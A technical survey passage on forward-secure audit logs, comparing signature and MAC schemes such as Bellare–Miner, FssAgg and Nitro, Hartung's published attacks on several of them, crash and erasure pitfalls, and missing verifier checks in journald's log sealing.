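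*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) adds public-key cryptography to audit logs, so that someone can check a log without being able to write it. Hartung notes in a 2019 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, that Logcrypt implicitly builds a forward-secure signature out of standard ones. Its main practical attraction is that a programmer can use a well-tested signature such as Ed25519 from an existing library.

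The drawback is that each epoch adds to the storage needed. An Ed25519 private key takes 32 bytes, and its public key and certificate take another 96. A year of hourly epochs therefore needs about 1.1 megabytes, and a year of one-minute epochs needs about 67 megabytes. A server can easily store that much, but a sensor may not be able to.

The list eventually runs out. Before it does, the signer can generate the next batch of keys, certify it with the last key of the old batch, and record the certificate as a log entry. Ma and Tsudik suggest this for their own schemes, and it works here too.

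### A fixed public key and a secret that the signer squares

*A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) avoids the list by giving the signer secrets that it can update, without anyone being able to recover earlier secrets from later ones. All arithmetic is modulo $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The signer erases $p$ and $q$ after setup.

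**Setup.** The signer picks random secrets $S_{1,0}, \ldots, S_{l,0}$, where $l$ is the number of bits in a hash output. It squares each one $T+1$ times to obtain the public values:

$$U_i = S_{i,0}^{\,2^{T+1}} \bmod N$$

The public key consists of $N$, $T$ and $U_1, \ldots, U_l$, and it never changes.

**Update.** At the start of epoch $j$, the signer computes $S_{i,j} = S_{i,j-1}^2 \bmod N$ for every $i$ and erases the old values.

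**Signing.** To sign entry $e$ in epoch $j$, the signer picks a fresh random number $R$ and computes $Y = R^{\,2^{T+1-j}} \bmod N$. It hashes $j$, $Y$ and $e$ together, which gives the bits $c_1, \ldots, c_l$. It then multiplies $R$ by those secrets whose bit is 1:

$$Z = R \prod_{i=1}^{l} S_{i,j}^{\,c_i} \bmod N$$

The signature is $(j, Y, Z)$.

**Verification.** The verifier recomputes the bits and checks that

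$$Z^{\,2^{T+1-j}} = Y \prod_{i=1}^{l} U_i^{\,c_i} \bmod N$$

The check succeeds for a genuine signature because squaring $Z$ another $T+1-j$ times turns $R$ into $Y$ and each $S_{i,j}$ into $U_i$.

In a toy example with one secret, $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $T = 3$ and the first secret is 3. Repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 9 for epoch 1, 4 for epoch 2 and 16 for epoch 3, and one more squaring gives the public value 25. To sign in epoch 2, the signer picks $R = 2$ and computes $Y = 2^4 = 16$. If the hash bit is 1, then $Z = 2 \times 4 = 8$. The verifier checks that $8^4$ and $16 \times 25$ are equal modulo 77, and both are 15.

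An intruder who arrives in epoch 3 finds the secret 16. To sign for epoch 2, they need a number whose square is 16 modulo 77. The four such numbers, 4, 18, 59 and 73, are easy to find if one knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$. For a 2,048-bit $N$ whose factors nobody knows, no practical method of finding such roots is known, and any such method would also factor $N$. For example, subtracting the root 4 from the root 18 gives 14, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Bellare and Miner prove that forging a signature for an earlier epoch is as hard as factoring. Their proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

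The toy case is insecure because it uses a single hash bit, and anyone could guess the bit and choose $Y$ to fit. A real scheme needs many bits and a secret for each. With 160 bits and a 2,048-bit $N$, the secrets and the public key each take up about 41 kilobytes. *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Abdalla and Reyzin, 2000) shortens the keys considerably. Its signer reads the hash output as one large number and uses it as the exponent of a single secret, but must then square that secret $l$ times per epoch instead of once.

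Very short epochs don't suit Bellare and Miner's scheme, because the verifier must square $Z$ once for every epoch between the signature and the end of the schedule. If a signer planned a year of 100-millisecond epochs, checking an entry from the first day would take more than 300 million squarings. With hourly epochs, it would take at most 8,760.

(Key-insulated and intrusion-resilient signatures also have evolving keys, but they involve a second device and aim to protect later epochs as well.)

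### Folding every tag into one value

Bellare and Miner's scheme and the key list both produce a separate signature for each entry. The signatures take up space, and the intruder can truncate the log by deleting the last few entries along with their signatures, as Ma and Tsudik point out for Logcrypt.

If the signer keeps only one signature value, that value must depend on every key the signer has used. Hashing the entries into a chain, signing the newest chain value and throwing away the previous signature destroys forward integrity. An intruder who holds the key for entry 5 could change entry 1, recompute the chain and sign the new value with that key. Only the discarded signatures would have been evidence of the forgery.

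Ma and Tsudik's forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication, or FssAgg, has this property. The MAC version starts with a shared key $A_1$. For the first three entries of the invoice agent's log, the signer computes

$$\mu_1 = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_1}(e_1)$$

$$\mu_2 = H(\mu_1 \,\|\, \mathrm{MAC}_{A_2}(e_2))$$

$$\mu_3 = H(\mu_2 \,\|\, \mathrm{MAC}_{A_3}(e_3))$$

After each entry, the machine replaces the key $A_i$ with $A_{i+1} = F(A_i)$, where $F$ is a one-way function. It then erases the old key, the entry's separate MAC and the previous running value. After entry 3, the machine holds the three entries, the running value $\mu_3$ and the key $A_4$.

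An intruder who breaks in at this point has to present $\mu_2$ to delete entry 3. They can't extract it from $\mu_3$ without inverting $H$, and they can't compute it from the entries without $A_1$ and $A_2$. Changing entry 1 would require $A_1$. They can still leave $\mu_3$ unchanged and add false entries from entry 4 onwards.

The verifier starts from $A_1$, recomputes every key and MAC, and compares the result with the signer's running value. A log of a million entries needs 32 bytes of authentication data, compared with 64 megabytes in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

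Protection against truncation depends on the signer erasing each old running value. If $\mu_2$ survives in a backup, the intruder can present entries 1 and 2 as the complete log, with $\mu_2$ as its valid running value. They can't extend that shorter log, because its next entry would need $A_3$, so a verifier who asks the signer to record a fresh random number will still detect the truncation. Hartung gives the first formal proofs for a defence of this kind. His signer writes a marker at the end of each epoch. When the verifier checks the log, the signer must show that it holds the key for the epoch the markers indicate. He says most earlier authors had argued only informally that their schemes resist truncation.

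Ma and Tsudik's signer keeps two running values under two independent sequences of keys. The auditor receives the first key of one sequence and can check the log without contacting a server, while the trusted machine keeps the first key of the other. A dishonest auditor can forge the auditors' value but not the trusted machine's. Ma and Tsudik concede that such an auditor could deceive other auditors until the trusted machine checks the log. A firm with three readers could perhaps keep a separate value for each. Each additional reader would require one more MAC and two more hashes per entry, and outsiders still couldn't check the log.

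Some recent loggers instead combine the MACs with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. According to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Nitro and the earlier QuickLog2 both do this. XOR is easy to undo, so anyone who knew the separate MAC of entry 3 could remove it from the total. To prevent this, the signer must erase the separate MACs here too.

In Katz and Lindell's older definition of security for an aggregate MAC, the adversary gets separate tags and must produce a valid total. An intruder on a logging machine has the total and looks for a different log with the same total. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* points out that a scheme can be secure against the first attack but not the second, and it gives a new definition for proving loggers secure.

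### Combining signatures with a pairing

The public version of FssAgg that has held up best uses BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. They rely on a pairing, a function $P$ that takes one element from each of two mathematical groups and satisfies

$$P(a^x, b^y) = P(a, b)^{xy}$$

Because an exponent can move from one side of the pairing to the other, the verifier can check a secret exponent without knowing it.

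Let $g$ be a fixed public element of the first group. The signer picks a random secret $x_1$ and derives the later ones by hashing, $x_{t+1} = H_1(x_t)$. Before the log begins, it publishes $X_t = g^{x_t}$ for every epoch. A second hash function, $H_2$, turns an entry into an element of the second group. The signature on entry $t$ is $s_t = H_2(e_t)^{x_t}$, and the signer combines signatures by multiplying them. After three entries it holds

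$$\sigma_3 = H_2(e_1)^{x_1} \cdot H_2(e_2)^{x_2} \cdot H_2(e_3)^{x_3}$$

The verifier checks that

$$P(g, \sigma_3) = P(X_1, H_2(e_1)) \cdot P(X_2, H_2(e_2)) \cdot P(X_3, H_2(e_3))$$

The two sides agree because $P(g, H_2(e_t)^{x_t})$ equals $P(g^{x_t}, H_2(e_t))$ for each entry.

To delete entry 3, the intruder would have to divide $\sigma_3$ by $H_2(e_3)^{x_3}$. They have the entry and the public value $X_3$, but the signer has erased $x_3$. Computing the factor from public values is an instance of the computational co-Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Hartung confirms that the scheme is secure under this assumption if both hash functions behave like random ones.

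The table below compares the schemes for $T$ epochs and $n$ entries, with one entry per epoch. The sizes are for Ed25519 in the key list, a 2,048-bit $N$ and 160 hash bits in Bellare and Miner's scheme, 256-bit keys and hashes in the MAC version, and the BLS12-381 curve for the pairing.

| Scheme | Signer's secret | Verifier's key | Authentication data | Work to check the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
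| Key list | 32 bytes per remaining epoch | 32 bytes, public | 160 bytes per entry | $2n$ signature checks |
| Bellare–Miner | 41 kilobytes | 41 kilobytes, public | 512 bytes per entry | $n$ checks of up to $T$ squarings each |
| FssAgg with MACs | 32 bytes | 32 bytes, secret | 32 bytes in total | $n$ MACs and about $2n$ hashes |
| FssAgg with BLS | 32 bytes | 48 bytes per epoch, public | 96 bytes in total | $n+1$ pairings |

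The BLS version moves the storage from the signer to the verifier, who needs about 25 megabytes of public keys for a year of one-minute epochs. It is also slow. On a 2008 laptop, Ma and Tsudik needed 30 milliseconds to sign an entry and five and a half minutes to check 10,000 entries. That is fast enough for an agent that writes a few hundred notes a day, and today's computers are much faster, but a busy server would have had trouble keeping up.

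### Faster schemes, and Hartung's attacks on three of them

*BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) presents Blind-Aggregate-Forward (BAF), a publicly verifiable scheme for devices with little computing power. Signing takes very little computation, but Hartung notes that the public key grows with the number of epochs. The same three researchers designed LogFAS to reduce the verifier's work instead. Checking a log of any length takes a small, fixed number of computationally heavy operations plus one hash per entry, and one short public key serves every signer in the system, but each signer has to store keys for every future entry.

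Ma had earlier adapted Bellare and Miner's signature scheme into BM-FssAgg and Abdalla and Reyzin's into AR-FssAgg. In Ma and Tsudik's tests, BM-FssAgg was the fastest of the three public versions. It took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and 21 seconds to check 10,000 entries, about a sixteenth of the time BLS needed.

Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke LogFAS, BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg. All three had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences with security proofs.

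**LogFAS.** A signature in this scheme contains a number $R_t$ for each entry and two combined values, $M$ and $s$. The verifier computes a number $z$ from the entries and checks that

$$\prod_{t} R_t = M \cdot B^{z} \cdot \alpha^{s} \bmod p$$

where $B$, $\alpha$ and $p$ are public. Nothing restricts $M$, so a forger can choose the entries first and solve for $M$ afterwards. They take a genuine signature, replace the entries with false ones, compute the new value $z^*$ and set

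$$M^* = \Big(\prod_t R_t\Big) \cdot B^{-z^*} \cdot \alpha^{-s} \bmod p$$

The equation now holds. The forger needs no secret key and doesn't have to break into anything. They can change the text of every entry in the log, but not the number of entries, because a separate ordinary signature covers that number.

A second attack exploits this separate signature, which covers only the signer's name and the length of the log. If two agents have logs of equal length, an attacker can swap these signatures, and each log will appear to come from the other agent. The designers' security model does not include this case, so the attack doesn't contradict their proof.

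Hartung's forgery contradicts the security proof for LogFAS, according to which anyone who forges a log with a new entry must have forged a Schnorr signature, a well-studied type on which LogFAS builds. The forgery leaves the Schnorr values $R_t$ and $s$ unchanged. They aren't a valid Schnorr signature on the new entry, but the LogFAS check doesn't require them to be. One of the LogFAS designers has acknowledged the attacks.

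**BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg.** In Bellare and Miner's scheme, the signer picks a new random $R$ for every signature. These numbers are hard to combine, so Ma replaced them with a sequence in which the signer computes each number from the previous one. In AR-FssAgg, the signature on entry $j$ is $\sigma_j = r_j s_j^{c_j}$, where $c_j$ is a hash that anyone can compute and the pair $(r_j, s_j)$ is the secret key. The signer squares both numbers $l$ times to get the next pair.

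Suppose an attacker sees the running value after each of the first three entries. Dividing each value by the one before it gives the separate signatures. The attacker then squares the first signature $2l$ times and the second $l$ times, which brings all three to epoch 3:

$$\tau_1 = r_3 s_3^{c_1}, \quad \tau_2 = r_3 s_3^{c_2}, \quad \tau_3 = r_3 s_3^{c_3}$$

Dividing $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ by $\tau_1$ removes $r_3$ and leaves $s_3^{c_2-c_1}$ and $s_3^{c_3-c_1}$. If the two differences were 5 and 3, the attacker would square $s_3^3$ and divide by $s_3^5$ to get $s_3$. Real differences are much larger, but the same approach works whenever they have no common factor, and an extra signature or two helps if they do. The attacker can then compute $r_3$ from $\tau_1$ and has the complete secret key for epoch 3.

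Hartung tested the attack with a 2,048-bit modulus on an office computer. Against AR-FssAgg, it recovered the key in under 0.05 seconds in all 250 trials, using three to seven signatures. BM-FssAgg has more secrets, so the attack requires more signatures. With SHA-256, it needed 258 to 264, and reconstructing the key took just under three minutes on average. With SHA-512, the whole attack took at most about 50 minutes.

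The attacker needs to see consecutive running values, and could plausibly get them by reading network traffic. A signer that regularly sends its log to a server may add only one entry between transmissions when activity is low, which exposes consecutive values to anyone who can read the traffic. They can then forge everything from the recovered epoch onwards without breaking into the signer's machine.

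In both proofs, Ma tried to show that a successful forger could be turned into a program for factoring $N$. A forger may request signatures on texts of its choice, and Ma wrongly assumed that the factoring program could request them too, when such a program receives only $N$.

The attacks on Ma's schemes depend on the related random numbers, so they don't affect the original signatures of Bellare and Miner or of Abdalla and Reyzin. Hartung did not attack BAF, and the MAC and BLS versions of FssAgg have neither the related random numbers nor the free value $M$. Still, the attacks are a good reason to prefer a list of ordinary signature keys when there is room to store the extra data. The list's security argument is short, and far more people have examined Ed25519 than any specialised logging scheme.

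### What a single running value cannot show

When signatures are aggregated, a disk error that changes one character in a log of 10,000 entries makes the check fail for the whole log, and the verifier can't tell which entry was changed. An intruder who can't forge the September entries can exploit this by damaging one of them, so that the firm can no longer prove that any of the others are genuine.

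Keeping the separate signatures alongside the running value would show which entries are intact. But anyone can multiply BLS signatures together, so an intruder who finds the separate signatures on entries 1 and 2 can produce a valid running value for a log that ends at entry 2. Ma and Tsudik call a scheme immutable if nobody can compute new running values from the separate signatures, and they extended FssAgg to make it immutable. Yavuz and colleagues object that the extension doubles the computation needed for verification.

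Hartung and several colleagues proposed a compromise that they call fault-tolerant aggregation. The signer keeps more than one running value, and each covers a different selection of entries. A small grid illustrates the principle:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | entry 1 | entry 2 | entry 3 |
| **Row 2** | entry 4 | entry 5 | entry 6 |
| **Row 3** | entry 7 | entry 8 | entry 9 |

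The signer arranges nine entries in a three-by-three grid and keeps one value for each row and one for each column. If entry 5 is damaged, the checks for row 2 and column 2 fail. Every other entry is still in a row or column that passes, so the verifier can accept eight entries and reject one. A 100-by-100 grid, which holds 10,000 entries, needs 200 values.

But if entries 1 and 5 are both damaged, rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 all fail, and the verifier can no longer confirm entries 2 and 4, although nobody touched them. More elaborate selections tolerate more errors but require more values, and the signer has to decide in advance how many errors to tolerate. The scheme seems well suited to disk errors and to an intruder who edits a few entries and hopes to go unnoticed. An intruder who wants to make the log useless can damage more entries than the scheme tolerates.

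The other difficulty is checking excerpts from the log. Suppose Harlow Ltd asks for every entry that concerns it, and the firm doesn't want to reveal the rest. A single running value won't work, because checking it requires the whole log. If each entry has its own signature, the firm can hand over only the relevant entries, but Harlow can't tell whether any are missing. LogFAS was meant to support excerpts, but even without the forgery, Harlow couldn't have used it to detect omissions, because it accepts any selection of genuine entries.

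Hartung designed a scheme that also lets verifiers check whether an excerpt is complete. The signer assigns entries to categories, numbers them within each category and signs these numbers together with the text. In the invoice agent's log, entries 1, 3 and 4 concern Harlow and would carry the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in that category. Entry 2, the rule about Dana's approval, can stay private. If the firm withholds entry 3, the category numbers jump from 1 to 3. The scheme uses the epoch markers and the proof of the current key described earlier to stop the firm from dropping the last entry of a category.

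Completeness depends on the categories being right. If the agent files a payment to Harlow under "miscellaneous", the excerpt passes every check without it.

### Signatures that a quantum computer could not forge

A large quantum computer could factor $N$ and compute the private keys of Ed25519 and BLS from the public ones. This is particularly damaging for a forward-secure log because an attacker could recover September's private key from the published public key, even if the signer had erased the private key. The attacker could then rewrite the whole log without breaking into the signer's machine. The risk matters most for records that must remain convincing for decades.

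The MAC schemes are less vulnerable to quantum attacks because they have no public key from which an attacker could compute the secret key. The best-known general quantum attack roughly halves the effective length of a secret key, so 256-bit keys leave an ample margin. A firm that needs only one trusted verifier can therefore already use Bellare and Yee's scheme or the MAC version of FssAgg.

The most usable option for public verification is KES, a key-evolving signature that updates Anderson's list by arranging the keys for all epochs in a tree. Cardano's block producers sign with it, and *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) calls it the most mature forward-secure signature in operation on any blockchain. The tree works with any ordinary signature at its leaves, so the whole scheme becomes post-quantum if today's signature is replaced with ML-DSA, which the United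 States standardised in 2024, or with one based only on hash functions. The signer's state grows only with the logarithm of the number of epochs.

In a simple version of such a tree, the signer hashes the public keys of all epochs together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte digest remains. It publishes that digest as the permanent public key. With hourly epochs, a tree of 14 levels lasts about 22 months. A signature then consists of three parts:

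- the ML-DSA signature itself, 2,420 bytes in the smallest version
- the public key for the epoch, 1,312 bytes
- the 14 digests that connect this key to the published one, 448 bytes

The total is 4,180 bytes. That would be a lot to add to every entry, but the signer can sign once per epoch, over a digest of all the epoch's entries. This doesn't weaken forward integrity, because an intruder who arrives in the middle of an epoch could forge its entries even if each were signed separately. The signatures then add about 100 kilobytes a day to the log. SLH-DSA, the standardised signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, would roughly double this, since its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes.

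A post-quantum signature doesn't protect records from an intruder who steals the signing key, unless the signer also changes its keys and erases the old ones. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes audit records for regulated AI systems on a platform run by Codebat Technologies and compares ML-DSA with SLH-DSA for signing them. Its three proofs assume that the signature is unforgeable in the standard sense, against an adversary who may use a quantum computer but doesn't have the private key.

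No post-quantum scheme yet replaces the BLS version of FssAgg. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (2026) puts a BLS aggregate at 48 to 192 bytes and reports that no post-quantum alternative has constant-size aggregates, even when all signers sign the same message. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* treats Pixel, a pairing-based signature that is forward-secure and easy to combine, as the standard to match, and names a post-quantum equivalent as the field's main open problem. It also lists lattice-based and hash-based signatures for synchronised signers, whose fixed time slots also make them forward-secure. Those schemes are designed for many blockchain participants signing in sync, whereas an agent's log has one signer and many different entries. For now, a publicly verifiable post-quantum log has to keep at least one full signature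 per epoch.

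## Running the scheme: erasure, delays, crashes and faulty verification

The security proofs for these schemes assume that the signer erases each key completely, tags each event as soon as it happens and never loses power, and that the verifier makes every check the proof requires. Real operating systems copy memory to disk, queue events and sometimes crash, and a programmer may leave a check out of the verifier. Any of these can let an intruder change or remove entries from before the break-in, often while every tag still passes verification.

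### Old keys that survive erasure

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that once the signer overwrites a variable, nobody can recover the old value. That may be true of the variable itself, but a key rarely stays in one place:

| Where an old key survives | How it gets there | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's memory | The programming language copies the key and frees the old copy without overwriting it | Keep the key in one fixed buffer and overwrite it explicitly |
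| Swap and hibernation files | The operating system writes memory to disk | Lock the key's memory against swapping, and turn hibernation off |
| The disk | A file system or solid-state drive writes the new key elsewhere and leaves the old one | Keep the key in a hardware module that really overwrites it |
| Backups and machine snapshots | A tool copies the whole disk, sometimes with the memory | Exclude the signer's key from both |

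Ordinary deletion can leave all of the data behind. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in conversations that an agent stored in an SQLite database. After they deleted the messages, all 35 secrets were still in the files, in pages that the database had marked as free. A signer that kept its key in such a database could leave its deleted keys there too.

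Nothing in the log shows that an old key has survived, so the operator has to search for copies.

Agents create an additional problem because operators often save an agent's complete state to resume a long task or undo a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent's operator saves a checkpoint on 20 September, when the signer holds $A_4$. On 30 September the signer tags the payment to Harlow Ltd as entry 4. On 2 October an update fails and the operator restores the checkpoint. The signer now has $A_4$ again and uses it to tag a different entry 4.

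Both versions have valid tags. If the verifier has already received the first version, the restored log looks like a forgery, although nobody has attacked it. If the verifier hasn't received it, the payment is missing from the record.

The best remedy is to run the signer outside the part of the system that the checkpoint copies. The agent then goes back to 20 September, while the log continues and records the restoration as a new entry. If the operator can only restore the whole machine, a signer with clock-based epochs should bring its key up to the current epoch before it writes anything. A signer with per-entry keys has no record of how many entries it signed after the checkpoint, so it should start a new log with the verifier. In both cases the checkpoint still contains an old key, so the operator must guard the checkpoint as carefully as the key itself.

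### Erasing a key when the model has copied the memory

Operators also erase keys to make old memories unreadable. If each memory has its own encryption key, destroying that key should destroy the memory, even in backups. Ameur and colleagues tested whether this works when a language model writes the memory, and found that it mostly doesn't.

Destroying the key to a message doesn't erase copies the model has made of its contents. For example, a user tells the agent her door code, the agent writes the code into a summary of the day, and a week later it copies the summary into a profile. The summary and the profile stay readable after the key to the original message is destroyed.

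In the largest test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the memory for ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. Acting as an attacker with every file and the current keys, Ameur and colleagues recovered 70 of the secrets after ordinary deletion. They still recovered 67 when each message or each epoch had its own key, all from copies the model had made.

The Linera system derives the key for each memory from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes every later memory that might contain that message unreadable. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

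The method also destroys many harmless memories. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the operator forgets a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with probability about $(1-p)^f$. When the model summarised whole sessions, the average memory drew on 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the memories. When the model processed only four messages at a time, the loss fell to 3.8 per cent.

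Linera guarantees confidentiality only if the attacker never saw the keys as they were before the deletion. A checkpoint from the day before would make the secrets readable again. Erasing a signing key does even less about copied information. If the agent has repeated a false account number in three summaries, each summary has its own valid tag.

### Entries that wait for their tag

Forward integrity protects an entry only once the signer has tagged it and erased the key. Suppose a signer tags waiting entries every 100 milliseconds, and a malicious attachment needs 50 milliseconds to take over the machine. The operating system logs an entry when the attachment starts, but the intruder can change that entry before the signer reaches it, and the signer then puts a valid tag on the false version.

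Paccagnella and colleagues, the designers of KennyLoggings, demonstrated such attacks in 2020. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* explains that ordinary audit systems queue each system call (a program's request to the operating system) for another program to write to disk later. An intruder who gains control before then can alter the queue. The logger eAudit shortens the delay by emptying the queue more often, but some delay remains.

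No check on the finished log can reveal the change. The remedy is to tag each event inside the kernel as it happens and replace the key immediately, before the intruder can take control. KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2 do this, but the operator has to modify and recompile the kernel to install them.

Nitro, the logger that *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* presents, avoids recompiling by using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Each processor core has its own key $K$, state $S$ and running tag $T$. When an event occurs on that core, Nitro does the following:

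1. It computes a MAC of the event under $K$ and combines it with $T$ by XOR.
2. It derives a new state $F_S(0)$, a new key $F_S(1)$ and, when it needs one, a mask $F_S(2)$ from the old state, where $F$ is a keyed function whose output looks random.
3. It overwrites the old key and state.
4. From time to time, it stores a copy of $T$ in the log, hidden by the mask.

The masked copies of the running tag stored in the log help the auditor find where tampering began. The auditor recomputes them from the initial secrets and looks for the last one that matches. Everything before that point is genuine. Without the mask, an intruder could take an old running tag from the log and use it to pass off a shortened log as complete.

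The key, the state and the tag take up 16 bytes each, or 48 bytes per core. On the 36-core test machine, that is about 1.7 kilobytes of secrets.

Tagging quickly is of little use if the logger can't keep up. The designers ran seven demanding workloads, 30 times each, and counted the entries that each logger lost:

| Logger | Entries lost, lowest and highest of the seven workloads |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31 to 98 per cent |
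| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 10 to 52 per cent |
| eAudit without tags | 0 to 5 per cent |
| Nitro | 0 to 2.2 per cent |

Most of the loss comes from how the loggers move data, since eAudit gave far worse results than Nitro even with the same cryptography. Nitro's designers also report that it performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs such as a web browser. QuickLog2 increased processor time by 16 to 895 per cent.

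These losses happened without any attack, but an intruder could plausibly cause them by flooding the logger with harmless events. If the signer numbers entries only when it tags them, lost entries leave no gap in the numbering. Numbering each event when it occurs would make the loss visible.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* claims full protection against truncation and replay of old entries, but only partial protection against side channels. The scheme's secrets are small and change constantly, so an eavesdropper has less to learn, but the proof assumes that nobody can read the kernel's memory before taking control of the machine.

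An agent that acts every few seconds doesn't need this speed, because its software can wait to run a tool until the signer confirms the entry.

### Crashes that look like deletions, and deletions that look like crashes

To save time, Nitro keeps each tagged entry in memory for up to about a second before writing it to disk. If the power fails during that time, the entry is lost. Nitro's security definition doesn't cover crashes, and neither do those of most earlier schemes.

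A verifier that allows for crashes has to tolerate damage at the end of the log. Let $c$ be the largest number of entries that the machine's temporary storage can hold. If the log ends at entry $n$, the last $c$ entries may be incomplete, and up to $c$ later entries may have been lost. With $c = 4$ and a log that ends at entry 11, the verifier can't assume that entries 8 to 15 are present and intact. The current key may be missing too. Replacing it means writing the new value and deleting the old one, and if the operating system deletes the old value first, a crash between the two steps leaves neither.

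In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2017), Blass and Noubir showed that an intruder can exploit this tolerance to hide a break-in. The intruder deletes the entries about the break-in along with the current key, then crashes the machine, so the verifier sees what an ordinary power failure might have left. The paper reports that every existing secure log was vulnerable.

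Their remedy, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in an order that looks random. An intruder who sees the file once can't tell which entries are the newest. If the intruder deletes some at random, they will probably remove old entries that should have been safely on disk, and the verifier will detect the loss. However, finding anything in the log requires decrypting all of it and putting it back in order, so SLiC is a poor choice for an agent's memory, which the agent has to search all the time.

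SLiC also assumes that the intruder looks at the log only once. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, published in 2019, considers an insider who can see the log file after every entry but can't see the keys until the break-in. For example, the insider could save a copy of the file after entry 100, then take over the machine at entry 500, restore the old copy, delete the keys and cause a crash.

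If the machine had really crashed at entry 100 and lost its keys, the verifier would have received the same data. A verifier that knows only the initial secret must therefore accept both logs or reject both, however the file is arranged. To distinguish them, the system needs something that survives a crash, such as an anchor elsewhere or a small protected memory whose contents an accident will rarely destroy.

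The 2019 design takes the second approach. It keeps two keys in protected memory, which the intruder can't read until the break-in. The first key changes after every entry. The second changes at random, on average once every $m$ entries, and the signer uses it to tag the entry at which it changes. Because the signer rarely replaces the second key, an ordinary crash will almost never interrupt the replacement. The verifier treats the log as untrustworthy if the second key is missing, and otherwise checks that the key matches the place where the log ends.

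An intruder who wants to remove $\ell$ entries more than a crash could explain succeeds only if the second key hasn't changed in the meantime. The chance of that is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{\ell} \cdot \frac{1}{\lfloor c/m \rfloor + 1}$$

When $c$ is smaller than $m$, the second factor is 1 and the bound gives the following values:

| Second key changes every | 10 extra entries deleted | 100 extra entries deleted |
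|---|---|---|
| 10 entries | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 100 entries | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

Changing the second key more often makes deletion harder, but it also makes an innocent crash more likely to destroy the key. Changing it every 10 entries instead of every 100 makes such an accident ten times as likely. The paper suggests using several slow keys, because a crash is unlikely to destroy them all. Even then, an intruder can remove the last few entries that a crash might have destroyed.

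An agent that writes a few notes a day can get most of the benefit more simply. The signer can wait for the disk to confirm each entry before continuing, so a crash destroys at most one entry. It can also store the new key safely before erasing the old one, so a crash never leaves it without a key and a missing key points to tampering. A crash between the two steps leaves both keys on the disk, and the signer has to finish the erasure when it restarts. All this depends on the drive confirming a write only after storing it, and some drives confirm too early.

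Crash safety and erasure conflict here. Linera writes its new key to a temporary file, then renames that file over the old one, so a crash leaves either the old key or the new one. But renaming doesn't overwrite the old file's contents, which can stay on the disk until the file system reuses the space.

### Eleven years of faulty verification in journald

The most widely available forward-secure log is in journald, the logging service of systemd, which most Linux distributions install by default. Administrators have to set up its sealing feature. After that, journald adds a MAC, called a seal, to each block of new entries and changes the key every 15 minutes. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine.

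The keys come from a seekable generator, which Giorgia Marson and Bertram Poettering described in 2013. A seekable generator lets the verifier jump straight to the key for any epoch. Theirs squares a secret number modulo $N = pq$ at each update, much like Bellare and Miner's signature scheme. The signer doesn't know $p$ and $q$, so it can only go forward one step at a time. The verifier does know them and can shorten the exponent:

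$$x_i = x_0^{\,2^i \bmod \lambda(N)} \bmod N$$

where $\lambda(N)$ is the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$. In a toy example with $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $\lambda(N)$ is 30. If the first secret is 9, the secret for epoch 1,002 would take 1,002 squarings. But $2^{1002}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 30, so the verifier computes $9^4$ and gets 16.

With 15-minute epochs, this hardly matters, because a year has only about 35,000 of them.

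Journald's log sealing shipped in 2012. The only security promise in the manual was that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws that had been present from the start. Each was a check missing from the verifier, and none involved breaking the MAC or the key generator.

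**Old entries under a recent key.** Each seal records its epoch, and the verifier correctly derived the key for that epoch. It checked that the sealed entries weren't newer than the epoch, but not that they weren't older. An intruder who stole a key on 5 October could therefore use it to forge an entry dated 2 September, or any other past date, which an evolving key should prevent. The fix is to require that every entry's date falls within the epoch of the key that sealed it. This changes only the verifier, so old logs remain readable.

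**Gaps between epochs.** If nothing was logged for 15 minutes, journald changed the key but wrote no seal. The verifier couldn't distinguish an empty epoch from a deleted one, so under some conditions an intruder could cut off the end of the log and continue from there. Dörre and Ottenhues recommended sealing every epoch, even an empty one, as Bellare and Yee's markers do. A laptop that wakes after a weekend can write a single seal that records how many epochs it slept through.

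**Unverified indexes.** A journal file contains indexes that let an administrator quickly find, say, every entry from the mail server. These indexes change whenever journald adds an entry, so the seals don't cover them, and the verifier has to compare them with the sealed entries. It made only some of the necessary comparisons. An intruder could therefore leave a properly sealed entry in the file but hide it from filtered searches. An administrator can avoid the problem by reading the log without filters, or by exporting the entries and building a new index on the verifier's machine.

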